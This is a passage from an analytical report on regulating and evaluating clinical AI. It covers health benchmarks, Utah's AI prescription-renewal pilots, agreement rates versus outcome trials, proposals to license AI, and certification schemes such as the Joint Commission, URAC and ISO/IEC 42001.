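The FDA is considering benchmarks that every maker would use, so that reviewers could compare products. HealthBench, the best-known existing benchmark, shows how this might work. OpenAI published it in May 2025 with 5,000 conversations about health, most of them artificial. OpenAI recruited 262 doctors who together had practised in 60 countries, and for each conversation a doctor listed what a good or bad answer would contain. The lists hold 48,562 criteria in all, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A model's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

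A list for the woman with the racing heart might give 10 points for sending her to hospital, 5 for asking about fever and breathing, and 5 for plain language, and take off 8 for blaming anxiety. An answer that sent her to hospital and asked the right questions, but used dense jargon and blamed anxiety, would score (10 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 35%. A clear, friendly answer that asked the right questions but never mentioned hospital would score 10/20, or 50%. Doctors can set the weights so that the answer omitting hospital doesn't score higher, but some of the thousands of lists will still have bad weights, and an average over 5,000 conversations won't show which ones.

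Doctors could not check every criterion for every new model, so another AI model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets the criteria. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of doctors on the criteria that several doctors had reviewed. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on macro F1, a measure that gives about 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The doctors also disagreed with one another, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average doctor in five of the seven themes that HealthBench covers.

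OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o from a year earlier. On a subset of 1,000 especially hard conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 reached 46% in August 2025. Doctors who wrote answers without AI scored below the newer models. When OpenAI gave doctors answers written by models, they could improve on those from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because they tend to write short replies and answers that mention everything score higher against a list of criteria.

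#### Counting harm

David Wu and colleagues built a benchmark that measures harm directly in *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), using 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug, and collected three expert ratings of how helpful or harmful each would be. They then tested 31 language models. Depending on the model, up to 22% of cases included a recommendation or omission that could cause severe harm. The best models were still about 10 percentage points safer than the generalist doctors who worked on the same cases.

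Omissions made up 77% of the harmful errors. This matters for any scheme that relies on a clinician to check the output, because a dangerous drug on the screen is easier to notice than a missing blood test. Models that did well on general benchmarks tended to be safer, but the correlation was only about 0.6, so a general benchmark score can't replace a test of harm.

#### Leaked answers, saturation and AI graders

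The FDA names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as weaknesses of public benchmarks. Contamination means that the test answers are in a model's training data. OpenAI put HealthBench's conversations and criteria online for anyone to use, and a foundation model's training set is so large that it can include such material unintentionally. A secret test would avoid this, but outsiders could not check the quality of its questions. An independent body could keep the questions secret and replace some every year, as medical exam boards do.

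A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. Multiple-choice medical exams are close to saturation, judging by the scores Afolabi and colleagues recorded. A benchmark may also not represent the patients who will use the product. HealthBench covers health questions in general, so a high score wouldn't show that a chatbot recognises relapsing sepsis.

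AI graders make large benchmarks affordable, and the FDA appears willing to allow them. It writes that its expectation of independence "would still be applicable" if the expert judge is a language model. By that standard, a company that built its chatbot on an OpenAI model couldn't use HealthBench's usual grader, because OpenAI made both models.

Innolitics suggests that doctors could judge 1,000 answers and a model calibrated on their judgements could grade the rest, with people auditing it and a second model checking it. This would save doctors time, but model graders are least reliable where mistakes matter most. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 14 of them and wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the safe ones. If doctors review only the 63 flagged answers, they will report that 1.4% of the answers are dangerous, when the true rate is 2%. If they also check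 a random 100 of the 937 answers that the grader passed, they have about an even chance of finding none of the six it missed. A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. For rare and serious errors, doctors therefore have to read many answers themselves.

### What the public told the FDA

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies all took part.

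Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring, hospital and surgeons' groups also wanted suppliers to do the monitoring, partly because small rural hospitals lack the staff, while patients asked for it to be transparent, MedTech Dive reported. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, had already called in early August for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation.

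The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, accepts using the two scales to decide how much evidence a product needs but opposes using them as a new classification system. It fears that makers would design around the boundaries if a small change in a product's position on the scales brought much heavier requirements. It wants objective criteria with worked examples. It also asks the FDA not to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it, since software that prepares questions for the next appointment differs from software that tells someone to change a dose today.

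That last request is reasonable, but the Chamber also wants the rating to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. A maker would then need less evidence because a doctor is checking, and the doctor would carry more of the responsibility, which the provider groups oppose. The experiments on automation bias support the providers. Having a reviewer should lower the rating only if the maker has tested how many errors reviewers catch.

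After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, device makers and doctors disagreed over how the agency should regulate generative AI. The device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

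### An insulin tool cleared under existing law

The FDA has already cleared one product with a language model in it, so existing law can accommodate at least some of these tools. On 23 December 2025 it gave 510(k) clearance (K253281) to a tool from UpDoc that helps patients with diabetes adjust their insulin under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation but a fixed protocol sets the dose, so the same readings always produce the same dose.

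This design makes the tool much easier to compare with clinicians. Testers can check the rules against what doctors would prescribe, one case at a time, as they would for any calculator. They can then check whether the language model records the patient's reading correctly, passes it on, and reports the dose without changing it, all of which have right answers. The design also helps explain how UpDoc could use the 510(k) route, since the FDA had years earlier cleared insulin-dosing software that did not use generative AI.

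A small randomised trial at Stanford, published in 2023, also gave the idea some clinical support. Over eight weeks, blood sugar came under control in 13 of the 16 patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin, and in 4 of the 16 who had usual care. With 32 patients, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the trial was too small to measure rare errors.

Officials don't seem to count UpDoc's product as generative AI. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services said that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices but none that used generative AI, MedTech Dive reported. Both accounts can be true if the department classifies a device by what produces its medical output, which for UpDoc is the fixed protocol.

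The sepsis chatbot couldn't easily copy UpDoc's approach. Doctors have no rule for deciding whether a patient who describes feeling "a bit off" should go to hospital, so the language model would have to make that judgement. The chatbot's maker would probably find no similar product to cite and would need the De Novo route. The FDA would then have to decide what evidence is enough, without any guidance of its own.

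## When is agreement with clinicians enough to let an AI act alone?

The Utah Department of Commerce announced the state's pilot with Doctronic on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, calling it the first state-approved programme in the US that lets an AI take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. How closely doctors must supervise the software depends partly on how often they agree with it.

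A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity, photographs the label on the old bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

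Utah's licensing rules would normally forbid this. In an agreement signed in October 2025, the state promised not to enforce some of them against Doctronic for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

### How supervision loosens

The agreement has three phases. Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after the software issues it. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

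The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office's consent, before doctors stop approving renewals in advance. (In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* already described the threshold as 250 per class.) Under the original wording, 250 patients renewing blood pressure pills could have been enough to allow unsupervised renewals of blood thinners.

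The list of about 190 permitted drugs leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It still includes levothyroxine for thyroid disease, metformin for diabetes and furosemide for heart failure, even though doctors commonly order blood tests for patients on all three.

The software must pass a case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information, a possible complication or more complexity than its thresholds allow. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

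In April the state's medical board asked for the pilot to be suspended, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The two sides later set up a joint working group. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the state.

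Utah has meanwhile gone further with another company, Nolla Health, which began a pilot in September in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. The software then treats 500 patients on its own, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

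### What the agreement rates measure

Doctronic's best-known figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's treatment plans agreed with those of the clinicians who saw the patients 99.2% of the time. The study did not test prescription renewals. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases, so the two often agreed on treatment while disagreeing about the illness. That can happen when several minor illnesses call for the same advice.

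The first figures on renewals came out in May and covered five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It sent the other 28% to doctors, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

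If the 69% applies to all the referrals, the software would have approved about a quarter of the requests that the doctors would have held back. Of every 100 requests, it recommended renewing 72, and the doctors wanted more information on about 6 of those. It referred the other 28, and the doctors agreed that about 19 of them needed a doctor's attention. The doctors would therefore have held back about 26 requests in total. Overall agreement is about 85%, and Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance, is about 0.61.

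Doctronic's data sheet also gives 97% as the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors found appropriate. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the software. The FDA considers this kind of one-sided check invalid in device tests.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, makes the better argument that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. It would be unfair to require more agreement than that, although a single program repeats its mistakes with every similar patient.

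### How harmful are the disagreements?

An agreement rate counts all disagreements equally. If doctors and software agree on 99% of 1,000 prescription renewals, they differ on ten. All ten could be about whether to supply 60 or 90 days of tablets, or all ten could involve patients who were bleeding internally and had their blood thinner renewed.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update about three months after launch, reports that disagreements between the software and clinicians ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic itself supplied the analysis of the disagreements. An outside team that tried to make the software misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thinks are unlikely to harm typical users.

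Serious errors are rare, so a small sample can miss them. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 in a group of medicines, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That rate might be tolerable for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop treatment, but it is far too high for blood thinners.

Agreement also can't reveal an error that the software and the reviewer both make. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, which came mainly from the patient and the dispensing record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a dispensing record may lack, including laboratory results, new diagnoses and hospital notes showing that a doctor had stopped a drug. Suppose the woman who had sepsis left hospital with damaged kidneys and was told to stop her metformin.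 If she forgets to mention this, the software and the reviewer may both approve a renewal, which the pilot will count as agreement.

The office considered requiring access to patients' full records but decided against it, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve each patient's record or arrange a free video visit, and note the reason if the patient declines both. For blood thinners, it also proposed screening questions about bleeding before each renewal, current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the state has since done so.

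### Laws that require a person to decide

Some states require a human to make some decisions, however well the software performs. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The law doesn't cover employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law largely governs. Texas has had a similar ban since September 2025, and an Arizona law requiring a medical director to review such denials took effect in July 2026.

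Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions without a licensed professional's review and approval.

Both the insurance laws and the Utah pilot require a person mainly when the software's answer is no. This makes sense for an insurer, since a wrong approval mostly costs money, while a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment. With prescriptions, a wrong approval can be the dangerous error. Utah's rules guard against it by limiting which drugs and patients are eligible, but they will eventually let the software approve renewals that no doctor has seen.

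A law can require a doctor to make the final decision, but it is much harder to require the doctor to think about the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of some 300,000 claims that a computer system had marked for denial. Cigna disputed the report.

### The case for agreement as the standard

Judging clinical AI by its agreement with doctors fits the way the law judges doctors. In a malpractice case, a court usually asks whether the doctor gave the care that competent colleagues would have given in the same circumstances. Software that makes the decisions those colleagues would make meets the same test.

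Developers can also measure agreement before any patient depends on the product. The benefit of a blood pressure pill may take years to appear, but a doctor can judge this week whether a renewal was sensible. Outcomes are an unreliable way to judge single decisions, because patients sometimes do badly after good care and well after bad care. If the software renews a pregnant woman's prescription for a drug known to harm fetuses, an experienced doctor reviewing the decision will recognise the mistake even if the baby is born healthy.

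Utah's memorandum adds that ordinary practice is a modest benchmark. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve queues of renewals with little review of each one, and pharmacists in most states can give a short emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. On this view, refusing software that does as well as a busy clinic would leave some patients without their medicine. The memorandum concedes, however, that recent test results matter most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face.

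### Experts can share a blind spot

The most serious objection is that experts can be wrong in a consistent way. The best example is a 2021 study of knee pain by Emma Pierson and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Black patients with arthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. One explanation was that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

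Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. Black patients reported worse pain than other patients. Comparing patients with the same radiologist's severity grade reduced this gap by 9% (95% confidence interval 3–16%), and comparing patients with the same model score reduced it by 43%.

So the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grades missed, more often in Black patients. The grading system was developed in Britain in the 1950s. A model trained to agree with radiologists would have scored well in testing and reproduced this racial disparity. The disparity matters because the grades influence who is offered a knee replacement.

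The study doesn't show that radiologists were grading badly by their own rules, or that surgery would relieve the extra pain, and it left more than half of the gap unexplained. Defenders of agreement can reply that software which copies today's experts leaves patients no worse off than they are now. That is a fair reason to use the software but a poor reason to stop looking for errors, because a flaw in one widely used program is harder to correct than a habit that some doctors have already dropped. Professional agreement isn't final in law either. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a 32-year-old a simple glaucoma test, although their profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

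Wherever possible, clinical AI should be tested against a reference that doesn't depend on the same experts, as the IDx-DR trial did with its reading centre. Prescription renewals have no such reference yet. In its letter to the state, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients whose drugs are renewed without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. If doctors already renew such drugs out of habit, software that agrees with them will renew them too.

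### Agreement is not benefit

Breast screening shows what a test of benefit can add. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

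AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and cut the number of readings by 44%. A test of agreement with ordinary double reading would have counted many of the extra detections as software errors, because the usual readers would have called those mammograms clear. However, some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and those women would have had treatment they didn't need.

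The researchers therefore waited to see how many women developed interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

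The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's aim of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher, but didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial also doesn't support letting AI read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read each one.

Trials like MASAI are slow. It recruited women in 2021 and 2022 and reported its main result in 2026, by which time the software on sale may have changed. Renewals also start from a stronger position than screening, because earlier trials have usually shown that the drug works, and the software decides only whether a patient should keep taking it.

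But Utah's update says there is no robust evidence of benefit from the service yet, since most outcome measures are planned for later phases. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed, but nobody has shown how many of those deaths easier renewals would prevent. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a 2026 commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups, so easier renewals may also lead some patients to miss them. Utah could test the service fairly cheaply by randomly assigning patients to the software or to usual renewals, then comparing missed doses, blood pressure and hospital admissions after a year.

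### Reviewers may defer to the software

Doctors in the Utah pilot review a recommendation the software has already made. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Suppose doctors deciding alone would have held back 15 of every 100 renewals that the software recommends. If seeing the recommendation changes their minds about six of those, measured agreement rises from 85% to 91% even though the software is no better.

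The reviewers queried 9% of the recommended renewals, so they clearly didn't approve everything. They also called 31% of the referrals overcautious, but that shows only that they were willing to be more lenient than the software. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the agreement rate measured before the change will no longer apply to the software in use.

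This objection is the easiest to meet. The state could have doctors decide a random share of cases before they see the software's answer. It could also slip in some requests that should clearly be refused and count how many the reviewers catch. Some doctors should also interview patients themselves, which would reveal questions that the software failed to ask. None of this requires new law or a long trial, and it would make the agreement rate much more informative.

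### Licensing AI like a doctor

Several proposals would treat an AI that acts alone less like a device and more like a new doctor. Utah's slides list physician-style licensing as one of four possible long-term models. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor its "digital residency", and the licensing division could then discipline the AI. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called in *Health Affairs* for a licensing framework with common standards of readiness for practice. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it.

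Licensing AI the way doctors are licensed is attractive because medical licensing doesn't rely on any single measure. A new doctor passes exams, works for years under supervision that loosens gradually, and can later lose the licence. Utah's phases already resemble a short residency. An AI licence could also be narrower than a doctor's and cover, say, renewals of blood pressure drugs for adults with recent kidney tests. The state could then grant more independence for low-risk drugs and demand outcome data for the rest. Utah says it requires more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo.

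Licensing an AI differs from licensing a doctor because a company can replace a model overnight. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system after its adoption without the same scrutiny. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version and require at least a partial retest after each significant change.

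A licence also makes someone answerable. According to the memorandum, Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

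Each renewal still goes out under a licensed physician's name, and the licensing standards for such professionals are unchanged, according to the office's FAQ. But in the October 2025 agreement, the state promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, the doctor named on the bottle may therefore neither have seen the case nor risk discipline for it, although the patient could still sue.

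Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. Software that sends a prescription without a doctor's approval would be at the highest level on the FDA's scale of independence. Yet the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Companies in the pilots are relying on federal regulators not to intervene, and that policy could change.

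## What does a certificate for clinical AI attest?

The supplier of a sepsis score may show a hospital one certificate for the software and another for how the company manages AI, and the hospital may hold a third for its own policies. Some issuers call these certificates accreditations. Only the software certificate requires evidence that the score detects sepsis, and even then nobody has tested the score on that hospital's patients.

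### Products: the CE mark and FDA authorisation

A notified body's auditors first visit the company that makes the software and check how staff handle design changes, complaints, suppliers and risks. They then read the technical file, which covers the intended use, the software's design and test records, the risk analysis, cybersecurity, the labelling and the clinical evaluation. In the clinical evaluation, the maker argues from its own and published studies that the product is safe and works as claimed. If the auditors are satisfied, the notified body issues the certificate. The maker then signs a declaration that the product conforms to the law and adds the CE mark with the notified body's four-digit number beside it.

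The notified body assesses the file of every class III device, but for most devices in classes IIa and IIb it reads a representative sample and works through others in later years. A company with several similar class IIa products can therefore sell one whose own test report no outsider has read yet. The certificate lasts up to five years, during which the notified body audits the company at least once a year and makes at least one unannounced visit. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would drop the five-year limit.

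FDA reviewers look at each product that needs an application but don't usually visit the maker before clearing a 510(k). In a 510(k) they compare the product with its predicate, whereas a notified body checks it against general safety and performance requirements. An FDA authorisation has no expiry date. A maker can choose its notified body but normally can't take an FDA application to a different reviewer.

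The public can usually learn more about an American product from the FDA's summary than about a European one, because EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. A hospital in Lisbon considering a class IIb sepsis score has to ask the supplier for the results.

### Hospitals: the Joint Commission

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most US hospitals, launched a certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. The programme is voluntary, is open to organisations that the Joint Commission does not accredit, and does not validate or certify products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. It also doesn't evaluate which uses of AI are appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). A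 certified hospital could therefore be using a sepsis score that performs poorly.

The standards have five areas:

- **Governance:** Reviewers may look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, as DHInsights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) explains.
- **Data management:** The hospital has to protect patient data from unauthorised access.
- **Risk and bias reduction:** It needs a plan for finding and reducing bias in its tools.
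- **Monitoring, evaluation and validation:** It keeps a registry of its AI products, tracks changes to them and watches their safety and performance.
- **Transparency, education and training:** It trains staff for their role and the tool they use, and supports patient education and consent.

These standards build on more detailed guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission wrote with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends encrypting all patient data and limiting what suppliers may do with them. Contracts should ban re-identification and let the hospital audit the supplier, and hospitals should keep strong contractual protections even for data that HIPAA no longer covers.

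The guidance suggests that hospitals ask suppliers how they tested for bias and in which populations, then check for it again on local data before and during use. It gives the example of a tool developed mainly on younger, healthy patients, which may do worse on older ones. The guidance sets no limit on how much performance may differ between groups.

The advice on transparency is the loosest. Hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant". A hospital that records consultations with an AI note-taker could read those words as requiring notice and consent or as leaving both optional, so they would be little help to the patients suing Sutter Health and MemorialCare.

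The Joint Commission and CHAI announced their partnership on 11 June 2025. The Joint Commission (2025) promised playbooks, tools and a certificate, and aimed to spread best practice to more than 80% of US health care organisations. They released the guidance on 17 September, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. It is not binding, but Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it shares themes with the FDA's guidance on AI devices.

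CHAI released its playbooks in June 2026, a week before the certificate. They turn the guidance into baseline controls under eight headings, including risk assessment, data management and supplier management. More than 100 health care organisations, including community health centres, helped develop them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The 2025 guidance also recommends confidential reporting of AI safety events to an independent body, but this is not one of the certificate's five areas.

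Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in late July that it was the first to earn the certificate. No one seems to have published a count of holders since then, but the number is probably still small.

### URAC, ISO/IEC 42001 and radiology

URAC, a nonprofit accreditor founded in 1990, opened its programme to users and developers of health AI in 2025. *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026), which URAC's chief executive presented to state insurance legislators, describes the standards. Users must verify that a system suits their patient population, test and monitor it in their own setting, and disclose its use. Developers must cover testing before release, drift, false findings and the limits of performance. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that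 the first three holders, announced in August 2026, were a population health company, an AI consultancy and a specialty pharmacy, with no hospital among them. URAC's website says the programme helps hospitals ensure that their AI tools are "safe, ethical, effective", but buyers should rely on the disclaimer on the same page, which says that the programme "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness".

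ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for managing AI in any industry. A company sets an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, chooses controls from a list, justifying any it leaves out, and audits itself. Private certification bodies then check the documents and whether staff follow them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a check every year. The company defines the scope, so a certificate may cover one product line or office and leave out the sepsis score. Net Health (2026), which sells software to health care providers, announced its certificate in June. Meeting the standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European standards bodies wrote a separate standard on quality management for that purpose.

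In 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) began to recognise radiology departments that attested to following its criteria for using AI (ACR, 2024). Outside review is now replacing that attestation, at least in a pilot. On 1 December 2026 the College launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The programme will evaluate governance, deployment and monitoring, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027, as Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

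| | What it covers | Who checks | Main evidence | How long it lasts | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU certificate for the CE mark | Maker's quality system and product files, often a sample | Notified body | Audits, test reports, clinical evaluation | Up to 5 years | Yes, for most clinical software |
| FDA authorisation | One product | FDA staff | Test results, often compared with a predicate | No expiry | Yes, unless exempt |
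| Joint Commission | A hospital's management of AI | Joint Commission | Policies, tool registry, monitoring and training | Usually 2 years for its certificates | No |
| URAC | A user's or developer's management of AI | URAC and an independent board | Management, testing and training plans | Usually 3 years | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management within a chosen scope | Private certification body | Audit of documents and practice | 3 years | No |

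A voluntary certificate can gain legal force if a state or insurer later requires it. According to Griffin's slides, state laws already refer to accreditation in other areas of health care.

### Three criticisms of the voluntary schemes

Companies that want the certificate, or sell the tools it covers, helped to write the standards. Raths reports in *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation* that URAC's advisory committee included people from Verily, Pfizer, the insurers' association AHIP and Aidoc, which makes radiology AI. Technology companies also belong to CHAI. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected to CHAI's plan for a network of AI testing laboratories because they feared that large incumbents would judge their smaller rivals.

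URAC replies that it removes applicants' names before an independent board decides. "Nobody can buy our accreditation," Griffin said in Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. Removing names protects against favouritism towards one applicant, but it can't correct a standard that is too easy for all of them. Industry experts are hard to avoid when they know most about the tools, but the certifiers could at least publish their full standards and the objections they rejected.

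A second criticism is that certifiers check paperwork instead of performance. Certifiers mostly concede this and say that they assess organisations rather than products. That would be a good answer if someone else always assessed the product, but the FDA never reviews some decision support software. The schemes do require monitoring, so a reviewer could check performance without testing the product. The reviewer could pick one tool from the hospital's registry, ask for last quarter's sensitivity, the number of cases behind it, and what the hospital did about any decline, and fail any hospital that had no figures, however detailed its policy.

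The third problem is the burden on small hospitals, which have to write policies, list their tools and train staff with few people to spare. The Joint Commission's William Walders told Healthcare Dive that it considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee, but dropped the idea because in some hospitals the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. Hospitals also decide for themselves which tools need oversight. Griffin said that URAC wouldn't expect a community clinic and a large academic centre to have identical protocols. This flexibility reduces the burden, but it means that two hospitals with the same certificate may have done very different amounts of checking.

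#### Do certified organisations do better?

It is too early to tell whether certification improves how organizations manage AI, because the first Joint Commission and URAC holders date from the summer of 2026. Simply comparing holders with non-holders would mislead anyway, because the first holders were probably better run to begin with. Hackensack Meridian, for example, had been refining its AI governance for years before it applied, according to its informatics chief (Hughes 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). There is some anecdotal evidence that applying changes what companies do. RediMinds, one of URAC's first three holders, wrote rules on employees' use of unapproved AI during its review, Pennic reports.

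The closest evidence comes from hospital accreditation. In a 2018 study in *The BMJ*, Lam and colleagues compared about 4,400 US hospitals, some accredited by private bodies and the rest inspected by state agencies. Among patients admitted with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Readmissions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%), and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did not differ significantly from those accredited by other bodies. The unaccredited hospitals were inspected too, so the study can't show what inspection itself achieves, but it gives little reason to expect much from a private certificate.

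### When the maker changes the model

A certificate describes the software or the organisation as it was when reviewed, but makers later retrain their models. In the United States, a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. Congress created an exception in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA explains how to use it for AI in final guidance, reissued in August 2025.

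The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of a sepsis score, for example, might propose to retrain the model every year on new records from its client hospitals. It would test each version on records from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release the version only if sensitivity stayed at 80% or more overall and did not fall in any age group. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release versions that pass these tests without applying again. It cannot release a version that fails, and a change outside the plan, such as offering the score for children, would generally need a new application.

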